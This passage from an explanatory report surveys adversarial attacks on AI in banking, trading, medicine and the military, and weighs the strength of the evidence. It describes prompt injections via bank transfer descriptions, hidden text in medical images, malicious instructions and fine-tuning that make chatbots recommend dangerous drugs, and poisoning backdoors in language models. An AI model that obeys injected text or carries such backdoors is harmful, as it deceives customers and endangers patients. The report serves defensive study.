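The study also tested only a white-box attacker and one small neural network, and it gives losses in notional units, not dollars. The attack kept each field within a plausible range but mostly didn't check that the fields agreed with one another, the weakness that FraudBench exposed. Adversarial training raised the AUROC under attack only from 0.658 to 0.666, about a tenth of the drop the attack caused, although Baviskar writes that it recovered much of what the model had lost. The training did make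 the model's probabilities more accurate.

Lenders should also be careful with the paper's formula for the best cut-off between approving and rejecting applicants, which appears to be reversed. If missing a defaulter costs ten times as much as rejecting a good customer, the lender should reject anyone with a default risk above 1 in 11. The printed formula puts the cut-off at 10 in 11, so the lender would approve almost everyone.

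### Companies that fool their investors

A company that publishes accounts writes the whole input, whereas a dishonest borrower controls only a few fields. Listed companies in the US file an annual report, called a 10-K, and investors, lenders and regulators put its figures into formulas to judge the company's health. Many of these formulas are public, so the company has white-box access to them. Fooling them gets the company a higher share price or a cheaper loan, and managers who own shares gain personally. Investors who overpaid for the shares lose money when the deception is discovered.

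*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such an attack could work. In its scenario, a company wants to raise its earnings per share (profit after preferred dividends divided by the number of ordinary shares) and lower its M-score, a widely used fraud measure that combines eight ratios from the accounts. A score above −1.78 suggests manipulation. The two goals conflict because the ratio with the largest weight compares profit with the cash that came in, so inventing profit without cash raises the M-score.

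The attack overcomes this by repeatedly checking which goal is further behind and concentrating on that one. Accountants and a lawyer helped Raff and colleagues restrict it to tricks from real frauds, such as recording sales that never happened or treating maintenance costs as new equipment. The researchers ran it on 979 annual reports from 402 companies with confirmed fraud. It achieved both goals in 49% to 66% of cases, depending on how much it could change each item, compared with 13% for the best simpler method.

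According to the paper's summary, a company could inflate its earnings by 100 to 200% in about half of cases while reducing its fraud score by 15%. The average change in earnings in the detailed results was smaller, at 33% with the tightest limit and 58% with the loosest. The larger figures describe only some of the companies.

The percentages are also unusual because the paper divides each change by the average size of the old and new figures, so a rise from $1 to $2 a share counts as 67% and a rise from $1 to $3 counts as 100%. Any change from a loss to a profit counts as 200%, the maximum, even if it is from a one-cent loss to a one-cent profit. The paper also counts any reduction in the M-score as a success, even if the new score would still make an investigator suspicious.

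An investor can get some protection by using a second formula. When the attack aimed only at the M-score, it also beat another fraud formula and raised earnings in 27% to 37% of cases. When it aimed at both formulas, it did so in 43% to 63%. A formula that the company doesn't know about therefore protects investors better than another well-known one. As Raff and colleagues point out, the attack doesn't help a company get false accounts past an auditor. Companies also faked their accounts long before machine learning existed. The study doesn't estimate how much investors would lose.

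### The two-cent transfer

Attackers can reach a bank's customers through the language model in the bank's own app. Vissers and Van hamme demonstrated this at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The attacker sends a customer €0.02 with a prompt injection in the transfer description. When the customer later asks the bank's AI assistant an ordinary question about recent spending, the assistant shows a fake request to log in again.

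This is phishing, which means tricking someone into giving away passwords or other secrets. Customers have learned to distrust such messages in email, but this one appears inside the bank's app and can mention real payments. Bunq's existing filters against malicious instructions missed this text because it looked like normal transaction data.

An attacker could reach 10,000 customers for €200 by sending each a €0.02 transfer, although a bank might well notice so many similar transfers. The assistant in the demonstration didn't move any money. The customer would still have to believe the message and hand over the details, and the attacker would then have to get into the account. An assistant that can make payments could remove both steps.

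The account comes from Blue41, the security firm that found the flaw and helped fix it, so the firm has an interest in making the danger sound serious. The account describes a controlled test and reports no victims. Blue41 says it checked the fixes with Bunq and that they worked. Its most practical advice is to keep transaction descriptions away from the assistant unless the customer's question requires them.

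### Trading on false news

People lied to move share prices long before computers could read the news. CU Boulder (2025) describes a case in which the people behind a false report about the company Farmland Partners had bet that its share price would fall. In 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. US shares lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes, but the fall was brief. That sum is a change in market prices, and the people who actually lost money were those who sold before prices recovered.

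Some investors now let language models trade for them, and brokers such as Robinhood allow customers to connect their own. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested how easily false news could mislead such a program. They added invented items to its news feed and recorded whether its decisions to buy, sell or hold 15 US stocks changed. False news changed 62% of decisions, while ordinary attempts to give the program new instructions changed only 14%. The new instructions usually failed because the program had a clear task and mostly kept to it, but false news was harder to resist because that task was to act on news.

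The program's decisions depended more on a report's style than on its substance. Two short false reports worked on all 15 stocks, but one stopped working when the researchers removed certain signs of credibility and left the claim unchanged. More capable models helped only partly. A set of the strongest attacks succeeded 65% of the time against the cheap model used in the main test and 45% of the time against GPT-5. The study did not include the newest models of late 2026.

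The attacks' financial effects did not match their success rates. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of trading in six stocks, starting with $10,000 and the option to borrow another $10,000. A single false item made little difference on average. A sustained campaign of good news left the victim $1,309 richer on average, mostly because one stock rose sharply, while a campaign of bad news cost the victim $309. The attacker controlled what the program traded, but the profit or loss depended on the market. Either way, the victim took on risks they hadn't chosen. To profit, the attacker would need their own money to trade with, as the people behind the Farmland Partners report had.

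Losses could be larger if thousands of these programs read the same false report and sold at once, but the simulation didn't model how trades affect prices. A program's design can partly protect a single account. When three specialised programs reported to a fourth, which passed a cautious summary to the trader, the attack's success rate fell from 75% to 9%. Letting the programs debate one another didn't help, because they converged on a false conclusion. Investors can also limit how much a program may trade on one unconfirmed report.

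Other attacks need more access or more skill. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, altered headlines in ways a human reader wouldn't see. One day of altered headlines reduced a simulated trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points, according to Wang and Saxena's summary. Before language models, *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020) showed that small changes to the list of waiting buy and sell orders could fool models that predict prices. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) steered a trading program by altering its live market data, though someone with that much access would probably have an easier way to get the money. *TradeTrap* (2025) describes research on attacks in finance as limited. These studies are all experiments, so they don't show how often such attacks happen.

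### What bank supervisors expect

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk that many banks had built their procedures around. The agencies expect the new version, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) gives national banks the same guidance. The agencies also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

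The new guidance covers conventional loan and fraud models but excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't apply to an assistant like Bunq's or to a language model that trades. Banks must decide for themselves how to control those systems. The agencies planned to ask the public for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones, according to KPMG (2026).

Even for conventional models, the guidance's sections on development, validation and monitoring don't mention deliberate attacks, so a bank could follow all of their advice without ever testing its models against someone trying to fool them. The sections recommend checking whether a model performs as expected and comparing its predictions with what later happened. That comparison would reveal a run of bad loans only after the bank had paid out the money.

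In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles on model risk (SS1/23) cover similar ground for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The EU's AI Act goes further on attacks. It treats scoring individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk and requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them, naming poisoned data and adversarial examples. The European Commission proposed delaying these duties in November 2025, so a lender should check which start date now applies. Fraud detection is exempt from the high-risk category, even though people try to fool banks' fraud models every day. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act covers the security of a bank's computer systems in general, including those that run its fraud models.

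## What can go wrong when medical AI is attacked?

A hospital can't reverse a birth defect the way a bank can refund a customer after a fraud, and it may take years to discover that a model has been missing tumours. The attacker's motive is less obvious than in finance, because most ways of harming patients earn the attacker nothing. Insurance fraud is an exception, since a false diagnosis can be worth money. Other possible attackers include blackmailers, hostile states, angry employees and perhaps a company that wants to sell more of its product.

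The studies that follow are experiments or forecasts, and none of them reports an attack that harmed a real patient.

### Dangerous advice from a chatbot

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hidden instructions could make a chatbot recommend a harmful treatment. In each of its 12 scenarios, a patient describes a complaint, asks for a treatment and then asks whether it is safe. In one, the patient is pregnant and has nausea, and the attacker wants the chatbot to recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. In others, the attacker promotes oxycodone, an addictive opioid, for a headache, or red ginseng for diabetes.

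The researchers ran each scenario three times with the attack and three times without it on each of three small, cheap models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), for a total of 216 dialogues. The attack added hidden instructions to the patient's request for treatment. For the most dangerous drugs, these instructions cited invented studies and guidelines. The chatbots gave the unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 dialogues with the attack (94%) and in 4 of the 108 without it (3.7%). In 75 of the attacked dialogues, the chatbot still gave the unsafe advice after the patient asked about safety.

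The 94% success rate covers very different harms. Red ginseng scenarios account for 45 of the 102 successes, and for a patient with diabetes the main danger is a delay in getting proper treatment. Without those scenarios, the attack still succeeded in 57 of 63 dialogues (90%). The paper also breaks the results down by severity, but those counts don't match its list of scenarios, so the totals are safer to quote.

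A second test used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of the leading models of October 2025. The models recommended thalidomide in 14 of 15 attacked dialogues and in none of the unattacked ones. The test covered a single scenario with five runs per model, so it proves that the attack can work on a strong model but is weak evidence about other drugs.

Both tests assume the attacker already controls something between the patient and the model. In the second, malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a bad extension, rewrote the message before sending it. Someone with that much control could also rewrite the chatbot's reply on the screen without attacking the model. The advantage of hijacking the model is that it will also answer the patient's follow-up questions convincingly. But the 94% applies only once the attacker has that control, and the study doesn't estimate how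 often that happens.

The patient must also be able to get the drug. Thalidomide normally requires a prescription, so a doctor and a pharmacist would have a chance to intervene. Anyone can buy ginseng, and a dishonest seller would profit from recommending it. The milder attack may therefore be more likely to reach patients.

### Newer models

Tests on models from 2026 gave lower figures, although they used different attacks. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), researchers added false hints to medical questions. With one kind of hint, GPT-5.4 gave wrong answers to 19.3% of the questions it had answered correctly without the hint. The figures for two other models were 40.5% and 65.9%. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice.

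A newer model isn't always safer. *INFUSE* (2026), a general test of prompt injection against AI agents, found that attacks compromised GPT-5.4 in 12.6% of runs and the older GPT-5 in 26.3%, but the small, cheap GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. Neither study covers the models the leading laboratories released in late 2026.

A hospital choosing a model would learn more from a test that measures harm to patients than from one that measures only whether attacks succeed. An attack can succeed without hurting anyone, for example by making a chatbot answer in a strange format. *MPIB* (2026), a collection of 9,697 medical test cases, therefore scores serious clinical harm separately from the attack success rate.

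### Hidden words in a scan

Hospitals regularly receive images from outside, for example when a patient brings a scan on a disc from another clinic. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether text hidden in such an image could make a model overlook cancer. They used 18 images of confirmed tumours, including liver scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. The hidden text was an instruction to name the organ but describe it as healthy. In some versions the letters were tiny or almost the same colour as the background, so a person would probably miss them. They also tried putting the instruction in the typed request or in an image shown to the model before the scan.

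Across 594 attacks, all four models missed many more tumours:

| Model | Tumours missed without attack | Tumours missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

These models are now old, and they were poor at the task even without an attack. The tumours were easy to see, yet the best model missed one in six. Every image showed a tumour, so the test also doesn't show whether an attacker could make a healthy patient look ill.

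Telling Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ethically reduced the success rate of attacks from 65% to 28%. The same instruction didn't protect the other three models, and neither did having a second copy of each model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation.

*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* reports similar results for surgery. Malicious text reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy over eight tasks from 80% to 45%, and that of three other models from 65–74% to 21–26%. Instructions that appeared in the images only early or only late had little effect.

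### Would a doctor notice?

Clusmann and colleagues recommend that human experts double-check critical decisions. This helps only if the experts can recognise bad advice. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues tested this in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026). They had 225 physicians from 42 countries make decisions about intensive-care patients with brain conditions, which was the physicians' own field. Each physician unknowingly used the same AI model under two sets of instructions. Under one set, the model steered them towards the correct decisions, and under the other, towards harmful ones.

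The share of harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and the share of correct ones fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the malicious version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians in the study suspected systematic manipulation.

The researchers gave the model its harmful instructions themselves, so the experiment assumes that an attack has already succeeded. It also used anonymised records, and on a real ward a nurse or pharmacist might have objected. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that a doctor's approval makes a hijacked assistant safe. Doctors are probably better protected against hidden text in a scan, provided they look at the scan before reading the model's answer.

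### Tampering with the assistant itself

Many medical AI assistants consist of a large company's model plus standing instructions that a smaller company writes and users never see. Whoever controls the smaller company's system can change those instructions or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples for a particular job.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tried both types of attack on summaries of real hospital discharge notes, using 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The attacks aimed to make the models discourage Covid-19 vaccination, prescribe ibuprofen together with the blood thinner warfarin (a combination that can cause serious bleeding), and order unnecessary tests. The table shows how often GPT-4 made each recommendation.

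| Recommendation | Normal | Malicious instructions | Fine-tuned on bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 100.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Ibuprofen with warfarin | 0.5% | 80.6% | 77.1% |
| MRI scan | 24.9% | 88.6% | 85.1% |

The middle column isn't very surprising, because the instructions told GPT-4 to add the two drugs and it mostly did. The last column is more worrying, since a buyer who read the assistant's instructions would find nothing wrong. Standard medical exams wouldn't reveal much either. GPT-4o scored 78.9% on one exam after training on the bad vaccine answers and 81.9% after training on good ones. The version that ordered unnecessary tests did slightly better on the same exam than its clean counterpart.

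Rewording the input before the model sees it lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o by 33 percentage points for malicious instructions and 43 for fine-tuning. An attacker who fine-tunes on reworded inputs can avoid most of that reduction. Yang and colleagues also advise developers to let users see all of an assistant's instructions, which takes little effort and would have exposed the malicious ones.

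### How few bad examples are enough?

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 security studies and concludes that 100 to 500 corrupted examples can be enough to poison a medical model, however large the dataset. If so, a hospital can't protect a model just by collecting more data. A technician who added two corrupted images to the archive each working day would reach 250, well within that range, in about six months.

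According to the review, this happens because training usually goes over the data several times. With three to five passes, 250 poisoned examples give the model 750 to 1,250 chances to learn the backdoor. Clean examples do little to undo this, probably because they lack the attacker's signal and so never contradict what the model has learned about it.

Most of the experiments behind this range were not medical. The review's main table pairs each type of model with a medical use, such as radiology, but its notes on the experiments list standard datasets of everyday images and general text, and only some medical images. A hospital should read the range as a reasonable warning from other fields.

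The best evidence that dataset size doesn't matter comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents the attack failed, so the lower end of the review's range must come from other experiments.

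Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than giving plausible but dangerous medical advice. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. In a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor. Many current models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters.

Yang and colleagues found that their medical attacks needed a lot of bad examples. The effect grew as the share of bad examples in the fine-tuning data increased, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at about 75%. This may be because the attack had no trigger, so the good and bad examples gave opposite answers to the same kind of question.

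Poisoning a model with vaccine misinformation doesn't require a trigger either. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.001%, with false claims about vaccines. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this took 2,000 articles, which the researchers generated for $5, and increased harmful content by 4.8%. The researchers measured this by giving the models short openings, such as the name of a vaccine followed by "risks", and reviewing what the models wrote. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests.

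Two thousand articles is at least four times the review's upper limit of 500, so this experiment doesn't show that a few hundred would be enough to spread medical misinformation. The two approaches also give different estimates for larger models. Alber and colleagues estimated that a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would need 40,000 articles, costing under $100, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*. They assumed that the poisoned share of the training data has to stay the same as models grow. If the number of articles had to stay the same instead, 2,000 would be enough. Neither study settles which assumption is right for misinformation, but the difference hardly matters to an attacker at these prices, and getting the articles into the training data would be harder than paying for them.

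Developers have some control over this risk because they choose what data to train on. In the dataset that Alber and colleagues examined, most mentions of medical terms came from PubMed, a medical research library run by the US government, but a significant share came from the open web, where anyone can publish. Developers can also check a model's answers against a database of established medical facts. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, this check caught 92% of harmful passages in the researchers' tests. Of the passages it flagged, 81% were harmful, so a busy hospital would have to deal with many false alarms.

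### Six to twelve months

Abtahi and colleagues also estimate that hospitals would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning. This estimate is expert judgement based on eight hypothetical scenarios the researchers constructed, rather than on observations of real attacks. They had medium confidence in five of the scenarios and low confidence in three.

In the radiology scenario, an insider poisons a pneumonia model so that it misses the disease in one group of patients. Detection takes 6 to 12 months because the errors look like a familiar inequality in health care. The estimated detection time is 3 to 6 months for a model that schedules operations. For one that allocates donated organs, it is 3 to 5 years, because the US performs only about 40,000 transplants a year and poor outcomes take time to appear.

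In the least convincing scenario, 200 to 500 people visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and tell doctors scripted lies. AI note-takers then add the lies to records used to train other models. The attack would cost an estimated $20,000 to $200,000, and so many paid participants would be very unlikely to keep it secret.

The reasons for delay are more persuasive than the exact number of months. Hospitals hesitate to search many patients' records for suspicious patterns because they worry about breaking privacy law. Abtahi and colleagues point out that US and EU law allows such searches for security, but hospitals must document their reasons and set up formal procedures. They also suggest running several different models side by side and investigating when the models start to disagree about one group of patients. They say this method, which some of them helped to develop, still needs testing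 before hospitals use it.

### Why not just change the record?

Someone who wants to harm one particular patient has little reason to attack the AI. Raff and colleagues argued that an intruder inside a hospital's systems would find it easier to edit the patient's record. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can add or remove signs of lung cancer in a scan. A convincing edit could deceive both the radiologist and the model, whereas hidden text deceives only the model.

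Poisoning one supplier's model could affect all of its customers, whereas an attacker who wants to edit records in 100 hospitals has to break into each one. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that the attack in their scenario would affect 50 to 200 institutions.

Suppose a poisoned model misses one extra cancer in every 10,000 scans, and 100 hospitals each use it to read 20,000 scans a year. Each hospital would miss two extra cancers a year, which its staff would probably attribute to chance, but together the hospitals would miss 200. If the poisoning took nine months to detect, the model would have missed 150 extra cancers by then, and only someone who could compare results across hospitals would have had much chance of noticing sooner.

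The attacker could not be sure the attack would work, because the backdoor might not survive the hospitals' own fine-tuning and the trigger has to appear in real patients' data. Poisoning suits someone who wants to cause widespread damage or extort a supplier, and who doesn't much care which patients are harmed.

### False claims on health insurance

Health insurance gives an attacker a much clearer reason to fool a model. Amerirad, Cattaneo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance*, considered a patient with a benign breast tumour who alters a mammogram so that the insurer's model classifies the tumour as malignant. The patient could then claim a larger payment.

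In one study, researchers trained a model on a public set of 116 mammograms, 64 with benign tumours and 52 with malignant ones, and then made small changes to the pixels, measured by ε (see the first section). The model's accuracy fell from 96% to 69% at an ε of 0.005 and to 39% at the largest setting. Larger changes are easier for a human assessor to see, so a fraudster has to balance fooling the model against being noticed. The 61% error rate at the largest setting is not the success rate for false claims, because it also counts malignant tumours that the model called benign, which wouldn't help a fraudster.

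A claimant could commit the same fraud more easily by submitting someone else's mammogram that shows a real malignant tumour, without altering any pixels. The insurer's best defence against either method is to ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory report on a tissue sample. Policies that pay a lump sum on diagnosis are probably more exposed than those that reimburse treatment, because a false claim for treatment also requires false hospital bills.

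Amerirad and colleagues cite estimates that fraud accounts for 3% of US health spending and about €56 billion a year in the EU. These figures are several years old and, like the total for card fraud, include much fraud that doesn't involve fooling a model, such as billing for treatment that never took place.

A clinic could also profit from the attack on test recommendations. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, malicious instructions increased GPT-4's MRI recommendations from 25% to 89% of patients. For 200 patients, that is about 127 extra scans. A clinic that earned $500 from each would make about $63,500, paid by the insurer or the patients. The scans could also hurt patients, because some were recommended for unconscious patients with pacemakers, which the scanner's magnet can disrupt. Even a false diagnosis recorded only to commit fraud can become dangerous if it stays in the patient's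 record and another doctor later relies on it.

### What the device rules require

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. Since 2023, the law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses and a list of their software components. These requirements cover security in general, while the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, which isn't binding, lists poisoning and evasion among the threats that makers should consider.

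The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires protection against unauthorised access, but this would not necessarily stop a technician who is authorised to add images to the archive. The AI Act also requires AI devices to withstand manipulation if they need approval from an outside assessor, and it places the same requirement on credit scoring systems. The original deadline for device makers was August 2027, though the proposed delay may have changed it.

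The EU's AI Act requires resilience to attack but doesn't say which attacks a maker must try or what success rate is acceptable. Lee and colleagues' claim that US and European rules have no requirements for robustness against attack is therefore too strong. Abtahi and colleagues make the fairer claim that EU rules have no specific requirements for testing it. A hospital can fill some of that gap by asking for the maker's test results, including the threat model. The EU is due to adopt detailed rules for its shared health data system by March 2027, and Abtahi and colleagues want those rules to include testing against attacks.

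Device rules may not cover the chatbots in most of these experiments, because their makers sell them for general use. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) reports that many of these tools are unregulated, and that ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, named misuse of AI chatbots the biggest health technology hazard of 2026. ECRI was more concerned about ordinary bad advice than about attacks. But according to TechTarget, about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million regular users asked it about health, so many people are getting medical advice from a product that no device regulator has checked.

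### Who bears the cost?

Attacks on medical AI can harm patients in ways that money cannot undo. Patients may also lose income, pay for extra treatment, or lose their privacy. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* gives the example of a badly secured hospital assistant that reveals which patients have HIV when someone tells it to ignore its instructions.

Clinicians remain responsible for the decision even if the model's output misled them, so they may face a complaint or lawsuit. If they have to check every recommendation from scratch, the assistant saves them very little time, and the hospital may lose much of the benefit it paid for.

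The hospital has to find the affected patients. In the example of the shared model, each hospital would have to recheck 15,000 scans from nine months. At five minutes each, that would take one radiologist 1,250 hours, or roughly eight months of full-time work, and the hospital would still have to read new scans. It may also have to call patients back, and report a breach if the attacker took personal data.

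After an attack on its training data, the manufacturer has to find the bad data, retrain the model, test it again and possibly get a regulator's approval, while customers stop using the product. It may not know which examples were bad. If it kept a record of where each example came from, it could remove one hospital's contributions and retrain on the rest, but without one it might have to discard the whole dataset.

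## What is at stake when military AI is attacked?

A fraudster gives up when an attack costs more than it earns, but a state at war doesn't need to make a profit. It might spend $1 million to hide a $100,000 truck if the truck carries shells that a battle depends on. A state that finds a weakness in an enemy's model in peacetime also has good reason to keep quiet until a war starts, so years without incidents are weak evidence that the model is secure.

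Attackers also have better access in war. Raff and colleagues rated white-box attacks, which require full knowledge of the model, as impractical against an average company, but an army may get that knowledge from an enemy drone that crashes behind its lines with the computer intact. An army also controls how its vehicles look to the enemy's cameras and in the photographs the enemy collects for training. A diagram in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) marks eight points where an enemy could interfere with a battlefield system, and the first is changing the surroundings so that the training data is wrong.

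A successful attack can make an army miss a threat, hit the wrong target, waste munitions or lose the advantage of surprise. A false warning could widen a war. Most of these harms, unlike the loss of a missile, have no price.

### Three uses

| Use of AI | Input an enemy can influence | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in drone and satellite images | The appearance of vehicles, aircraft and the ground | Whether to strike, take cover or keep looking |
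| Summarising intelligence with language models | Web pages, social media posts, documents and messages the enemy expects to lose | What analysts read first and whether to raise the alarm |
| Planning and logistics | Obstacles on a route, position signals, reports of damage and stock | Which way to go and what to send where |

An enemy who knows that a language model reads intercepted messages can put a prompt injection in one, perhaps telling the model to leave a certain unit out of its summary. A plausible lie might work better, as false news did against the trading program described earlier. If fake messages made a routine exercise look like preparation for an attack, a government might put its forces on alert, and the other side might then do the same.

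In logistics, the harm from an attack depends on what the vehicle is carrying. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* mentions resupply and casualty evacuation as jobs for self-driving military vehicles. A vehicle that mistakes a shadow for a ditch will slow down or go around it. A twenty-minute delay matters little if the vehicle is carrying rations, but it could kill a wounded soldier.

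The public field evidence below is nearly all about recognising objects in images.

### Printed patterns seen from the air

Several teams have tried to hide vehicles from detectors, models that find objects in an image and give each a confidence score. The researchers adjust a pattern on a computer until a vehicle's score drops, then print the pattern and put it on or around the vehicle.

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) placed adversarial sheets on the roofs of three real cars. The sheets cut the detector's average confidence by 25% to 80%, depending on the car, the light and the place. (The paper's text gives a maximum of 85%, but the largest average drop in its results table is 80%.) Detectors usually ignore objects that score below a set threshold, so a large enough drop can hide a car. With a threshold of 0.5, a car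 that normally scores 0.9 would still be detected after a 25% drop, at 0.68, but missed after an 80% drop, at 0.18.

Some of that effect may have come from covering the roof. In the digital tests, a random pattern cut confidence by 29% in a side street and 51% in a car park, compared with 71% and 88% for the designed patterns. The outdoor test did not include a random pattern. Simulated rain, fog and other weather reduced the designed patterns' effect to 62% and 77%. Strips laid around a car worked better than a roof sheet in the digital tests but worse outdoors.

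In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) give the camera heights as about 40 and 60 metres and suggest that small errors in placing the strips spoiled the strips' effect. Their outdoor figures are the same as those in the 2021 paper, so the two papers count as one field test.

Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested printed adversarial patterns in the Californian desert for *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. They had a drone film a Jeep, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), ran the video through four versions of a detector, and found the patterns "entirely ineffective". Glare, dust and trees distorted the patterns, but also made the Jeep itself harder to detect. The team judged some results by eye. It also designed the patterns using photographs of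 other places, and an army with a captured model and time to photograph the terrain might do better.

Height probably explains part of the disagreement. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a two-metre panel on vehicle roofs, using only colours that a particular printer could reproduce. The attacker had full knowledge of the model, which marks the pixels that belong to vehicles. These are the results for cameras looking almost straight down:

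| Camera height | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 4% |

Each row covers only 55 to 68 simulated images, but the effect of height has a simple cause. From higher up, several dots of the pattern merge into one camera pixel and the fine detail disappears. Across all heights, success also fell with camera angle, from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. Time of day made less difference, with success rates between 11% and 17%.

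Against detectors that draw a box round each vehicle, the panel hardly worked, doing at most 2.6 percentage points better than an ordinary panel of the same size. Shrestha and colleagues also printed the pattern, stuck it on toy vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to the simulated heights. It failed in all 21 pairs of photographs. By the 3/n rule given earlier, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, and the simulation had predicted 12%, so this test doesn't prove that the pattern is useless.

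Attacks can look far more effective in digital demonstrations because the researchers choose the images. The team succeeded on all 24 images when it designed a separate printable pattern for each, but on only 42% of them when it used one pattern for all vehicles. An army can't choose which photograph the enemy will take, so its success rate would be closer to 42%.

By contrast, *VFACamou* (2026) describes patterned clothing that reportedly kept hiding people from five detectors outdoors as their pose, distance and angle to the camera changed. Its success rate counts every video frame in which the detector misses the person, including any it would have missed if the person had worn ordinary clothes.

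These tests suggest that printed patterns threaten low-flying drones more than satellites. A larger pattern would still work from further away, but the size of a truck's roof limits how large the pattern can be.

### Tyres and stripes

Russia has covered some of its bombers' large surfaces with tyres. Satellite photographs from August 2023 show a Tu-95 with tyres on its wings at Engels air base, which Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

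The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* presents this as official confirmation of Russia's purpose. But Moore, as quoted, describes only an effect on models, without naming a weapon or saying what Russia intended. The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* reports that a Russian military channel that showed a fighter covered in tyres didn't explain them either.

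The most likely purpose of the tyres is still to confuse image matching. Ukraine was starting to use missiles that compare an infrared picture of the target with stored images, and tyres could break up an aircraft's outline in that picture. But neither Moore nor The War Zone reports how many missiles missed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

In June 2026, while Ukraine was using AI-assisted drones against supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, Russian trucks appeared in black and white stripes. The aerospace researcher Todd Humphreys told the broadcaster RFE/RL that such trucks no longer look like the pictures the drone's AI model learned from, although a person can still easily recognise them. Bright stripes may even help a human pilot to spot a truck. According to RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), the result also depends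 on the quality of the drone's sensors and whether it has a thermal camera. These reports also give no measured effect.

Neither side's advantage lasts long. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to stop working once the model has trained on thousands of pictures of it, and one truck has already appeared with swirls instead of stripes. Moore worried that if retraining takes six months and the enemy can put something new on the wings the next day, the model will always be trained on outdated disguises.

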